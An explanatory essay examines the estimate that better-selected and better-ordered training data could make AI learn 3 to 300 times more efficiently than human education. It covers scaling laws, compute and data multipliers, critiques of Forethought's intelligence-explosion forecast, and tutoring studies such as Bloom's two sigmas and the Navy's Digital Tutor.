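# Selected and well-ordered training data as a learning advantage of AI over human education

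## What "better data" means and how its value is measured

People who forecast AI progress ask how much faster a learner would advance with ideal material, in an ideal order, than a person does through life and school. The question arises because the developers of a language model, a program that learns to continue text, choose everything it reads. They can discard bad pages, restate good ones more clearly, write new ones and decide what comes first. A child learns from whatever its parents, teachers and surroundings happen to supply. In a 2025 estimate of how far AI software can improve, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put the gain from better data at 3 to 300 times. That figure could refer to words read, computing done or years spent, and these do not change in proportion to one another.

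### How a language model learns from text

A language model reads text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average. At every position, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over the text. Giving 50,000 tokens equal probability produces a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 3.4 is equivalent to choosing among about 30 equally likely tokens.

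Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a simple way to estimate what training costs. Running a model over one token takes about two arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find the adjustments takes about four more. So training compute comes to roughly six FLOPs per parameter per token:

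C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOPs, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Doubling the amount of text increases the compute as much as doubling the size of the model. Running a trained model over a text takes a third of the compute needed to train it on that text.

To draw a scaling curve, researchers train a series of models on larger and larger budgets and plot the loss, or a test score, against compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly along a power law: doubling the number of parameters, with plenty of data, multiplies it by about 0.95. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that separates the size of the model from the amount of text:

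L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. A fixed compute budget has to be split between parameters and tokens, and the best split turned out to be to increase both in equal proportion as the budget grows. Chinchilla, the model built to test this, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, using about 6 × 10^23 FLOPs. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large and used the same amount of compute.

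In this formula D is a bare count. A token of spam and a token from a good physics textbook weigh the same.

### Four ways to improve a corpus

Researchers have four ways of making a token worth more, and "better data" may refer to any of them.

- **Filtering** keeps some documents and discards the rest: the makers of DCLM-Baseline, an open corpus, cleaned up a crawl of the web and scored the remaining pages with a trained classifier, and Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put the share of text that survived at 2.1%.
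- **Rewriting** has a language model restate an existing document in another form, for example by turning a web page into questions and answers.
- **Generating** produces new text from a topic or an outline: the Cosmopedia corpus holds more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that a language model wrote to order.
- **Ordering** leaves the documents alone and changes when the model meets them, say simple stories first and research articles last.

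Filtering can only remove information and ordering adds none, so any gain from them must come from training less on poor or badly timed text. Rewriting and generating text involve a second model, which was itself trained on an enormous amount of text. With generated text in particular, some of what the first model gains is knowledge from the second, so good presentation doesn't explain the whole gain.

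Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also distinguishes between the quality, quantity and coverage of data. Higher quality means the text demonstrates the same skills to a higher standard. Greater quantity means more of the same, and wider coverage means skills that were absent before, such as how to operate the machines in a factory. Only higher quality is better data in the strict sense. But a curated corpus often differs from a raw one in all three respects, and when it does, it is hard to tell which of them produced a gain.

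### The compute multiplier and the data multiplier

If one series of models is trained on raw web text and a matching series on a curated corpus, each series has its own scaling curve, which plots score against training compute. If the curation worked, the second series reaches any given score with less compute, so its curve lies to the left of the first. The horizontal distance between the curves at equal performance is the compute multiplier. The vertical distance is less useful because five extra points may be much harder to gain on one test than on another.

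*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) introduced the measure as the "compute-equivalent gain" for improvements that developers add after training. To calculate it, one measures the score with the improvement at compute C, estimates the compute C′ that would give the same score without it, and divides C′ by C. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced this single number with a function of compute, f(C), where the improved method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method does with C. Because f can vary with compute, a published multiplier may apply only at the compute level where it was measured.

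The data multiplier counts tokens instead. If a model with one billion parameters reaches some score after 160 billion tokens of raw text, and the same score after 20 billion curated tokens, the data multiplier is 160/20 = 8. By the 6ND rule, the raw run takes 9.6 × 10^20 FLOPs and the curated run 1.2 × 10^20, so the compute multiplier is also 8, because the number of parameters cancels out. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports a real case in *BeyondWeb* (2025). An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the company's rewritten text needed 23.2 billion tokens to match its score after 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus. Both multipliers are therefore 7.7.

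Forecasters often multiply a run's actual compute by its compute multipliers and call the result effective compute. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, explains that better software or data in effect gives a developer a larger budget. With a multiplier of 8, a run of 10^24 FLOPs counts as 8 × 10^24 FLOPs.

Effective compute can mislead as a measure because it combines progress that reduces the compute needed for existing AI abilities with progress that makes new ones possible. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists this among its limitations and notes that the first kind of progress may be faster than the second. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, called its teacher, is the clearest case. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That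 is a multiplier of more than thirty, but it doesn't give a developer who already has the teacher a stronger model.

### Why the two multipliers come apart

The data and compute multipliers in the example both equal 8 because the model's size is held fixed. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens, so a developer can save tokens by building a bigger model, without improving the text. If the curated run had used a model with four billion parameters and needed only 10 billion tokens, the data multiplier would have risen to 16 and the compute multiplier would have fallen to 4. The compute multiplier can also be the larger of the two. In the *BeyondWeb* experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model outscored an 8-billion-parameter model that had trained partly on Cosmopedia. Both trained on 180 billion tokens, so the smaller model saved no tokens but used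 2.7 times less compute.

A fairer comparison finds the best model size for each corpus separately. In the simplest case, curation makes every token worth eight raw ones. Then 8D replaces D in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the best model size for a given loss stays the same, and both multipliers are still 8. Real curation may not work this way. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) added a quality term to the formula and tested it by injecting noise into training text. Effective data fell less than proportionally as quality dropped, and cleaner data allowed substantially smaller models. However, injected noise covers only a narrow range of the things that make a text bad to learn from.

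Repetition also makes the data multiplier differ from the compute multiplier. Strict filters leave little text, so developers train the model on it several times. If only 5 billion of the 20 billion curated tokens are distinct and the model reads each of them four times, the data multiplier is 8 by tokens read and 32 by distinct tokens. The compute multiplier stays at 8, because rereading a token takes as much compute as reading a new one.

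Repeated passes over the same data also have a limited benefit. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured the value of a repeated token by replacing D in the loss formula with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is the value of each compared with a fresh one. The first repeats are worth nearly as much as new text. After that η falls, and the total benefit of repetition approaches a ceiling. With the constants they fitted, a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter can gain at most as much from repetition as it would from additional fresh text about four times the size of the original dataset. The ceiling is lower for larger models.

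A filter's multiplier tends to shrink as training gets longer. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed this with models that match images to captions. When the models saw 128 million samples, training on the best tenth of the data beat training on all of it by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million samples, the unfiltered data did better, because the models had already seen each sample the filter kept about 32 times.

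Mohri and colleagues found the same reversal in text. They compared a 670-million-token sample of the web with five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample beat all five for models of at least 330 million parameters, given enough training. At that point, no amount of extra training brings a model trained on the filtered data to the same loss, so there is no horizontal distance to measure. How much this matters in practice depends on where the curves cross. For a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, they extrapolate that the crossing could come at about 10^30 FLOPs, more than a million times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

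Many multipliers leave out the compute used for curation. Suppose someone obtained the 20 billion good tokens by running a 3-billion-parameter model over all 160 billion raw ones. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, that takes 9.6 × 10^20 FLOPs, exactly as much as training the small model on the raw corpus, so curation saves no compute overall. The same amount of compute would be negligible relative to training a model a hundred times larger, or if a hundred developers shared the curated corpus.

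Researchers differ in how much of the compute used to prepare data they count. *DataOrchestra* (2026), which presents a system that picks a cleaning plan for each document, counts every language model's pass over the corpus. Qin and colleagues, who also tested paraphrased text, leave the paraphrasing out of their compute totals, reasoning that it happens outside the training loop. Hardly anyone includes the compute used to train the model that does the rewriting or generating. Epoch AI cites this omission as one source of very large measured gains.

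### The baseline and the test

A multiplier compares one corpus with another, and the choice of baseline can affect it more than the curation does. *BeyondWeb*'s multiplier was 7.7 against RedPajama but 2.7 against Nemotron-Synth, a corpus of web pages that Nvidia had already selected and rewritten, with the same model size and the same 14 benchmarks. *FLUX* (2026) reports that a new filtering pipeline needed 8.04 × 10^20 FLOPs to reach a score that took 1.227 × 10^21 with DCLM, a multiplier of 1.5. This may well be a greater achievement than 7.7 over RedPajama, because DCLM's makers had already thrown out nearly everything on the web. None of these baselines resembles a human childhood, so no multiplier over web text, however large, directly measures an advantage over human education.

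Multiplying together gains from different studies is also risky. When Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of changes to model design and training one at a time, the separate gains implied a combined multiplier of 21.7, but all the changes together gave 7.9. They did not test data, but the same thing could easily happen there, since a filter and a rewriter may both help by removing the same junk.

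The measured value of data depends on the test as much as on the baseline. Loss is the natural measure for a single corpus, but it cannot rank different corpora if each model is tested on held-out text from its own corpus, because repetitive text is easier to predict than varied text. Researchers therefore have to give all the models the same test. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three outside collections of text. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They found the best model size for each corpus and compute budget, then drew scaling curves to determine how much less compute models trained on each corpus needed to reach a reference score.

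On that exam, training on the Pile, a deliberately varied collection that includes computer code, patents, legal opinions and medical papers, gave worse results than training on an older corpus of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han suggest that code and patents may do little for multiple-choice questions in plain English, and they expect that a coding test would have produced very different numbers. A corpus can also score higher because it resembles the test. Text that a model has rewritten as questions and answers looks more like a benchmark than the original page did, so part of its multiplier may come from practice with the test's format.

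## The estimate: a gain of 3 to 300 times from better data

The estimate of 3 to 300 times is part of a larger forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Davidson and Houlden model what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research, so that better AI designs better AI while the stock of computer chips stays the same. They count everything that improves AI apart from extra compute as software, including training data. How long progress could continue on software alone depends on how far software would then be from its "effective limits", beyond which nobody could get more ability out of the same compute. They think it would be far from those limits, partly because training data could be improved.

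### From the AI to the brain, and from the brain to the limits

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance in two stages, with human learning as the point between them. They put the brain's computation at the equivalent of 10^15 FLOPs a second. Thirty years last about 10^9 seconds, so someone who becomes an expert by the age of thirty has used about 10^24 FLOPs.

Davidson and Houlden assume that the AI is trained with 10^28 FLOPs, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could manage by the end of the decade. They also assume that the trained AI does as much useful research per FLOP as a human expert. This fits their definition of full automation, in which 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each researcher at a company. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have the equivalent of 900,000, and if it can run 10^21 FLOPs a second,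 it has enough compute for a million brains. On these assumptions, the AI needs 10,000 times as much compute as the expert to learn to do the same work. Davidson and Houlden call this a toy calculation, and they widen the estimate from four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six because the compute figures for both the AI and the brain are uncertain.

They list seven sources of gain between human learning and the effective limits, and guess a range for each. Five have little to do with how well the material is selected or presented: the small amount of data a brain receives for its size (10 to 100,000 times), the physical constraints on brains (3 to 100), the variation in ability between people (3 to 10), fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm (3 to 30) and better coordination than language allows (3 to 10).

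The sixth, "low fraction of data is relevant", reflects that machine learning experts have spent most of their lives on other things. Davidson and Houlden allow at most eight hours a day of focused, relevant learning, and think the true average could be much lower because people also spend time on subjects such as poetry and history. An AI could study relevant material around the clock. Dividing 24 hours by 8 gives the lower figure of 3. Davidson and Houlden don't derive the upper figure of 10, but it would correspond to 2.4 hours a day, or about 26,000 hours over thirty years. For someone who became an expert after 10,000 relevant hours, the factor would be 26, which is above 10, but Forethought puts "at least" before the whole range.

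Studying for more hours a day saves compute as well as calendar time, because the 10^24 FLOPs cover every second of the thirty years, asleep or awake. A learner that spent all its compute on relevant material would need a third as much compute.

The seventh factor, "data quality could be much higher", concerns the hours that do go to relevant study. Davidson and Houlden argue that people can learn much more efficiently when an outstanding communicator has worked hard to organise and present the material. During an intelligence explosion, they add, AI could assemble even better material, including demonstrations of performance well above the human level. They conclude that the gain seems to be "at least 3X and plausibly 300X". Their argument is three sentences long and includes no experiment or calculation to support either number.

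### What the 300 adds to the total

Multiplying the low ends of the seven ranges gives nearly four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives nearly fourteen:

Low: 10 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 ≈ 7,300

High: 100,000 × 10 × 300 × 100 × 10 × 30 × 10 = 9 × 10^13

Davidson and Houlden thought an upper end of 14 orders of magnitude was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the AI and the brain gives their published range of 6 to 16.

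The cut for double counting makes the factor of 300 less important. If the factor were 10, the high ends would multiply to 3 × 10^12, or 12.5 orders of magnitude, and without any quality factor they would multiply to 11.5 orders. Both are above ten, so the published range could stay the same even if ideal material were worth no more than ordinary material. If Davidson and Houlden had instead subtracted a fixed four orders of magnitude, replacing 300 with 10 would lower the upper end from 10 to 8.5 and the end of the full range from 16 to 14.5.

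They convert orders of magnitude into years using the recent growth of effective compute, about tenfold a year. At that rate, a gain of 3 times equals a little under six months of AI progress, a gain of 10 times equals one year, and a gain of 300 times equals about two and a half years. The relevance and quality factors together, at 9 to 3,000 times, equal between one and three and a half years. These are years of progress from compute and software combined. In the model, software accounts for half of recent progress, so two and a half of these years equal about five years of software progress at the old pace.

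The estimate depends on reading the gains "upwards", as more ability from a fixed amount of training compute. A gain of 300 means that a learner who trains with 10^24 FLOPs on ideal material becomes as capable as one who uses 3 × 10^26 on ordinary experience. Forethought doesn't claim the "downwards" equivalent, that a learner could match the thirty-year-old expert with a three-hundredth of the compute, which would take about five weeks at the brain's speed. Davidson and Houlden think the downward limits could be much closer, because there is some minimum amount of compute below which nobody could train human-level AI.

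Most published compute multipliers are downward gains, meaning they measure the compute saved at equal performance. The upward gain is the same size if the scaling curves for raw and curated data run parallel, and smaller if they converge as compute grows. In an extreme case, Mohri and colleagues found that the curves for raw and filtered web text eventually crossed. For a fixed stock of text, the upward gain from filtering may therefore well be smaller than the downward gain, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect the upward gain to be larger for learning efficiency in general. Their argument requires material that stays good as the learner's budget grows, so someone probably has to keep writing more of it.

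### Where the numbers came from

An earlier version of the argument had no separate figures for data. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note from February 2025, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill observed that the brain receives too little data, that people spend only a small part of their time on focused academic learning, and that the quality of the data could be much higher. For all the gains beyond the brain, from data and algorithms together, they used a range of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude from a forthcoming work by Davidson. They started from a hypothetical GPT-6 that needed 10^29 FLOPs of training, which made it five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. Adding those five gave a total of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13, compared with 11 in the August version.

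When readers questioned the August ranges in an online discussion, Davidson said he had based them on interviews. He had asked various people how learning could become more efficient than it is in the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, and had others review the results. He described the estimates of the limits as especially speculative.

One reader objected that the paper gave no argument for its ranges. The reader found nothing in it to rule out gains of three thousand or three million times from better data, or to make them less likely than gains of up to 300 times, and added that the known physical limits on computation barely constrain how efficient learning could become. The reader also worried that a forty-page paper with equations and a simulation would make people overestimate how much evidence it contained.

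Davidson accepted much of this. He agreed that he had probably understated the uncertainty, and he added warnings about guesswork to the paper. But he maintained that the guesses carried some information, because the interviews might have turned up no large improvements on the brain and they turned up several. He also argued that readers can see roughly where the numbers for some factors come from. His examples were the brain's shortage of data, the share of that data that is relevant and the variation between people, but they did not include data quality.

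His defence seems right that better data would help, but weak on how much. The fact that several informed people could think of ways to improve on human learning material suggests a gain, but gives little reason to choose 300 times over 30 or 3,000.

Another reader thought the upper limit might be too low. This reader added up the high ends of the seven ranges and got 14 orders of magnitude, while the paper then had 12. The reader did not find even 14 excessive, because nobody has good reference points for what arbitrarily advanced technology can do, and the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson corrected the sum to 14 but left the cut-off at ten. He replied that transistors had started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas the brain still uses energy more efficiently than the best chips.

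The paper gave a historical reason for doubting such large gains. Epoch AI had found that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 100 in three years, and it had not found a much larger improvement over any period. The reader pointed out that this is a downward gain, while the disputed range is about upward gains, and Davidson agreed that the precedent was weaker evidence than he had thought.

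He also reran the forecast with the upper limit raised from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The probability of more than three years of progress within a single year hardly changed, while the probability of more than ten years of progress rose by about ten percentage points from roughly 15%. A larger data factor would therefore mainly raise the probability of the most extreme outcomes.

### Three kinds of gain in one factor

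The quality factor covers clearer presentation, better order and demonstrations of superhuman skill. The first two help a learner reach knowledge that somebody already has. Tutoring experiments test something close to this on people, so their results offer some check on the lower figure of 3. Superhuman demonstrations have no counterpart in human education. If these demonstrations account for most of the difference between 3 and 300, studies of good teaching can't confirm or refute the upper figure.

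Someone or something also has to produce the demonstrations. Forethought's 2026 essay on data bottlenecks does not give a new estimate of the quality gain, but it introduces the term "human-quality ceiling" for roughly the best data that developers can easily derive from human experts and the things they have built. Improvements have so far moved training data closer to this ceiling. Companies filter out text far below it and now pay specialists for material close to it. OpenAI, for example, reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at around $150 an hour, to build financial models as demonstrations. There is no stock of better material above the ceiling, so an AI has to construct it, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result.

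That is possible, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. But it uses compute, and the forecast holds compute fixed. If a developer spends nine times as much compute on producing demonstrations as on training with them, the total is ten times the training compute, and a gain of 300 shrinks to 30. Reusing the demonstrations in later training runs would spread that compute over more runs, though less so if each generation of AI soon needs better ones. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge the difficulty in general terms when they list as possibly aggressive the assumption that extra effective compute will keep improving AI as much as before, even if good data starts to take significant compute to generate.

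Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites guesses that AI companies already use around 20% of their compute to generate data. Davidson told the publication that "the market economy will find a way" around shortages. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, was more doubtful. He expects the need for data to slow an intelligence explosion, because an AI needs data to master the research process itself. In its 2026 essay, Forethought also expects a slowdown, but a fairly minor one. It would be surprised if problems with data made the explosion take more than twice as long.

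Distillation can help an AI catch up with a stronger teacher, but the most capable AI has no stronger teacher. It can learn from its own slower and more careful work, which is probably only somewhat better than its usual work. A factor of 300 is therefore more plausible for an AI that is catching up than for the leading AI, but the estimate is about how far the leading AI could go.

### The hours outside study

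The relevance factor looks like the safer of the two because anyone can check the division, but its weak point is assuming that hours away from focused study contribute nothing. A child who plays, argues, gets lost and repairs a bicycle is learning to plan, notice mistakes and understand other people, all of which a researcher does at work. If the brain needs sleep to consolidate what it took in during the day, sleep also counts as learning time.

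Forethought's own account of training an AI researcher supports this. In its 2026 essay, Forethought expects developers to use some specialised material on AI research, but also mathematics, computer security and software engineering, where practice carries over, and tasks that teach general skills such as problem solving and staying coherent over long projects. Much of this material would fail a strict test of relevance, but developers would include it because it makes the AI better at research.

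How much of a human life counts as irrelevant also depends on what the learner is for. History lessons may be a waste for a system that only has to improve training algorithms. For an AI meant to do any job a person can do, far more of ordinary experience is relevant, so the possible gain is smaller. These points don't show that the factor is below 3, since people spend many hours on things that teach them nothing useful for their work and may average well under eight relevant hours a day over thirty years. But the estimate needs a ratio of how much the learner learns, and 24 to 8 is a ratio of hours.

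### Gains over the web and gains over a life

Multipliers over web text have the wrong baseline for Davidson and Houlden, who need the gain over what a person meets in life and school. Getting from one to the other takes a third quantity, the worth of ordinary human study material relative to raw web text:

gain over human study = gain over raw web text ÷ worth of human study material relative to raw web text

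If the best possible corpus is worth 50 times as much per token as the raw web, and school textbooks are worth five times as much, the gain over human study is only 10 times. Students already have some of the advantages that web filters are meant to supply, because textbooks have editors, courses have an order, and teachers answer questions. Part of any gain over the web comes from removing spam and duplicates, which schools don't assign to students.

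The estimate could also be too low. Nobody has made ideal training material, so the gains from existing corpora are a minimum for what is possible, at least for the models and tests in question. In the same online discussion, Davidson argued that internet text is very poorly targeted at teaching AI to do important real-world tasks, and that with abundant AI labour developers could write curricula aimed at the skills that most need improvement. Filters only choose among pages that people wrote for other purposes, so the measured gain from filtering may be a poor guide to the value of material written for the learner.

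The value of human study material relative to web text is also very hard to measure. Reading is a small part of how children learn. They also see and handle things, act and immediately find out what happens, and there is no agreed way to express this experience in tokens. Without one, the gain over human experience would remain uncertain even if we knew the exact gain over web text.

By the time AI can automate AI research, it will have learned from filtered and rewritten text and from the work of paid experts, so some of the gain of 3 to 300 times over human material will already be in use. The total distance to the limits is unchanged, because an AI that needs 10,000 times the brain's compute despite better data must have a correspondingly worse learning algorithm. But more of the remaining improvement then has to come from algorithms, and a developer at that point could not expect to gain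 another 3 to 300 times by improving its training data.

It is unclear how much recent progress came from better data. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large fraction of the efficiency gains that researchers attribute to algorithms. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes experiments to isolate data's contribution to measured software gains. The results would show how much of the estimated gain from better data developers have already achieved.

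### Whether an efficient learner would gain as much

Almost all the evidence on curation comes from models that need vast amounts of text. Forethought estimates that a present-day language model learns from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Davidson and Houlden, however, apply the quality factor to a learner that is already as efficient as the brain. The gain from curation might shrink or disappear in such a learner.

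There are reasons to expect the gain from better data to shrink as learning algorithms become more efficient. If a learner needs a thousand examples to pick up an idea, it matters a great deal whether 900 of them are noise. A learner that needs only three can find them in a messy collection and lose little by ignoring the rest. Forethought's 2026 essay relies on this when it argues that a shortage of data won't stop AI from learning real-world jobs, because an AI with a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's could learn from messy data, as people do. Such an AI could still learn better from clean data, but the essay's argument suggests that the gain would be smaller.

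Good data may also mean something different for AI than for people. According to Forethought, today's AI has mastered ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and code files that use the idea in different settings. The original paper would not have been enough, and a handful of papers written by AI would not be enough to teach the next idea. For such a model, better data largely means broader and more varied data. A human student with one excellent textbook does not need thousands of tutorials. When curation improves a language model by supplying many versions of the same fact, it may make up for a weakness that the brain does not have.

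An efficient learner could also gain more from good material in some ways. It can follow a subtle explanation that a weaker learner would miss, and one well-chosen counterexample may correct many of its beliefs at once. Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on the subject. A clear proof can save a mathematics student weeks, but someone learning to swim still has to practice in the water, however good the explanation.

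Multiplying the seven factors assumes that each gain keeps its full size when the others are present. Davidson and Houlden themselves raised the risk of double counting, which is particularly clear for data quality and the learning algorithm. If a better algorithm is better partly because it copes with bad data, then improving the algorithm leaves less to gain from cleaning the data. The combined gain may then fall well short of the product, as it did for the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. This can't yet be tested on an AI that learns as efficiently as a person, because no one has built one. For now, the closest available test is on people, who already learn from little data and whose teachers vary enormously in skill.

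## How much the best teaching speeds up human learning

Davidson and Houlden's range of 3 to 300 times relies on the claim that people learn much faster from an outstanding communicator. Education researchers have tested versions of this claim for decades by teaching some students much better than others and comparing their scores. Most of them reported the gain in scores, not the time saved, so their results must be converted into time saved before they can be compared with a factor of 3.

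### Bloom's two sigmas

Research on teaching usually reports results in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and an effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students fall within one standard deviation of the average, and an effect size of 1 lifts an average student from the 50th percentile to the 84th.

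In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom wrote that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations, or two sigmas, above students in an ordinary class. That would lift an average student to the 98th percentile. Bloom relied almost entirely on experiments by two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel re-examined their dissertations in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024). Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils aged roughly 9 to 14 to whole-class lessons, tutoring or "mastery learning", and taught them probability or map-making for three weeks. In mastery learning, pupils have ordinary class lessons and then a quiz, and those who score below a pass mark get corrections and a second quiz.

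The tutored pupils scored two standard deviations higher than the whole-class group. But they also took the quizzes, with corrections and retests for anyone who scored below 80% or 90%, and this gave them about an hour more instruction a week. The mastery-learning pupils, who had the quizzes but no tutors, scored 1.1 standard deviations above the whole-class group, which leaves about 0.9 for the tutoring itself.

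The blog Isegoria quotes the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn, who points out that the tutors in the dissertations were undergraduates studying education, with only one week of training. Bloom's result is therefore weak evidence about what outstanding communicators can achieve, and better evidence that checking and correcting each pupil's work helps a great deal.

Broader reviews found much smaller effects. According to von Hippel, a 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik found an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations, and a 2020 review of 96 randomised studies by Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan found 0.37. Only one study in the first review reached two standard deviations, and none in the second did.

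Much of the gap comes from the tests. In the 1982 review, tutoring raised scores by 0.84 standard deviations on tests the experimenters had written and by 0.27 on standardised tests. Anania and Burke taught topics their pupils had never studied and tested only what they had just taught. Their tutoring also replaced lessons, whereas most programmes add tutoring to lessons, sometimes in tiny amounts. In one evaluation of four large American school districts, pupils got about half an hour of tutoring a week, and only those in Chicago benefited, by 0.06 standard deviations.

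VanLehn's 2011 review is more favourable to tutoring. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, the review found that human tutors raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations, software that responds to each step of a student's solution by 0.76, and software that only checks the final answer by 0.31. In the figures that VanLehn (2012) presented, software that discussed the reasoning within each step had a smaller average effect (0.40) than software that responded only to the steps themselves, contrary to a common assumption that finer-grained interaction always teaches more. If a good explainer were worth several times an ordinary one, human tutors should have raised scores much more than the step-checking software did.

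*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) reports a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations from tutoring software across 50 evaluations, but much of the variation in gains depended on whether the evaluators used local or standardised tests. In school mathematics, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found perhaps a small benefit over regular classes (*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*).

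### From effect sizes to speed

Suppose a student normally gains g standard deviations over some period, and better teaching adds d. The student then covers in one period what would otherwise take (g + d)/g periods:

speed-up = (g + d) / g

Von Hippel equates two standard deviations with about five years of learning in middle and high school, so g, the normal gain in a year, is about 0.4 standard deviations. Adding the average tutoring effect of 0.37 raises the gain to 0.77, which is a speed-up of about 1.9. Young children progress faster, and for a child who normally gains a full standard deviation in a year, the same tutoring gives a speed-up of only about 1.4.

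The result therefore depends heavily on g. Saga Education, which runs intensive tutoring in Chicago high schools, raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the evaluators concluded that this doubled or tripled a year's normal gain. If an extra 0.37 tripled the normal gain, g was below 0.2. Saga's pupils spent 45 minutes a day with a tutor. If that came on top of an ordinary lesson of the same length, they studied mathematics for twice as long, and their learning per hour rose by at most half.

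The formula fails if d and g come from different tests. Dividing Bloom's effect of two standard deviations by 0.4 would suggest that three weeks of tutoring taught as much as five years of school. But the pupils in the ordinary class also started from nothing, and they may have gained two standard deviations on the same narrow test. In that case, tutoring doubled the speed of learning.

It is safer to fix a standard and measure how long students take to reach it. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) cites earlier work showing that letting students skip what they already know and concentrate on the rest saves up to a third of the time, a speed-up of up to 1.5 times. The paper adds that learners differ in speed by at least four to one, largely because some know more to begin with.

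### The Digital Tutor

The strongest case for a large speed-up comes from the US Navy. DARPA, the American military's research agency, wanted to give new recruits the skills of experienced computer technicians in the 16 weeks the Navy already allowed for basic training in the job. Fletcher and Morrison evaluated the result for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre.

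The developers first interviewed technicians whom colleagues considered the best in the fleet, and picked out the problems and insights that had taught those technicians the most. They auditioned computing experts in half-hour tutoring sessions and chose 24. The 24 tutors then taught a group of recruits almost the whole course, nearly always one to one, while the developers recorded every conversation. About half the money went on finding the tutors and running this human-taught course.

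The developers then turned the recordings into software. The Digital Tutor tracks what a student does on real Navy systems, infers what the student has misunderstood and selects the next problem accordingly. It asks students to explain right answers as well as wrong ones, and rarely gives answers or direct hints. Students who finish a topic early get harder problems, so everyone takes the same time and the faster students learn more. Recruits typically used the software for six hours a day, then studied with a Navy instructor for two.

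In 2012 the evaluators compared 12 graduates with 12 people who had completed a 35-week classroom course and 12 technicians who averaged 9.6 years in the fleet and had been picked by their commands as especially capable. Teams of three spent two and a half days repairing faults taken from a database of 20,000 requests for help, which ships had sent ashore when their own technicians couldn't solve a problem.

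| Measure | Digital Tutor (16 weeks) | Classroom course (35 weeks) | Fleet (9.6 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired, out of those attempted | 104 of 140 | 33 of 87 | 52 of 100 |
| Average troubleshooting points per team | 132 | 50 | 70 |
| Harmful changes left behind, per fault attempted | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Knowledge test, out of about 350 | 272 | 164 | 132 |
| Security exercise, share of possible points | 44% | 45% | 69% |

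The raw troubleshooting scores are a better guide than the effect size, which was 4.19 compared with the fleet group. That is more than twice Bloom's figure, but the two are not comparable, because the standard deviation here is the spread among four teams of three in each group, and teams tend to differ less than individuals do.

Students taught by the Digital Tutor scored much higher after 16 weeks than classroom students did after 35, so they learned at least 2.2 times as fast (35/16). In an earlier test of the unfinished software, students who had used it for seven weeks outscored graduates of a 19-week course on a knowledge test, a speed-up of at least 2.7. Estimating more than a minimum requires the crude assumption that scores rise steadily from zero. On that assumption, graduates of the finished version learned 3.6 times as fast as classroom students, as measured by the knowledge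 test, and 5.9 times as fast, as measured by troubleshooting.

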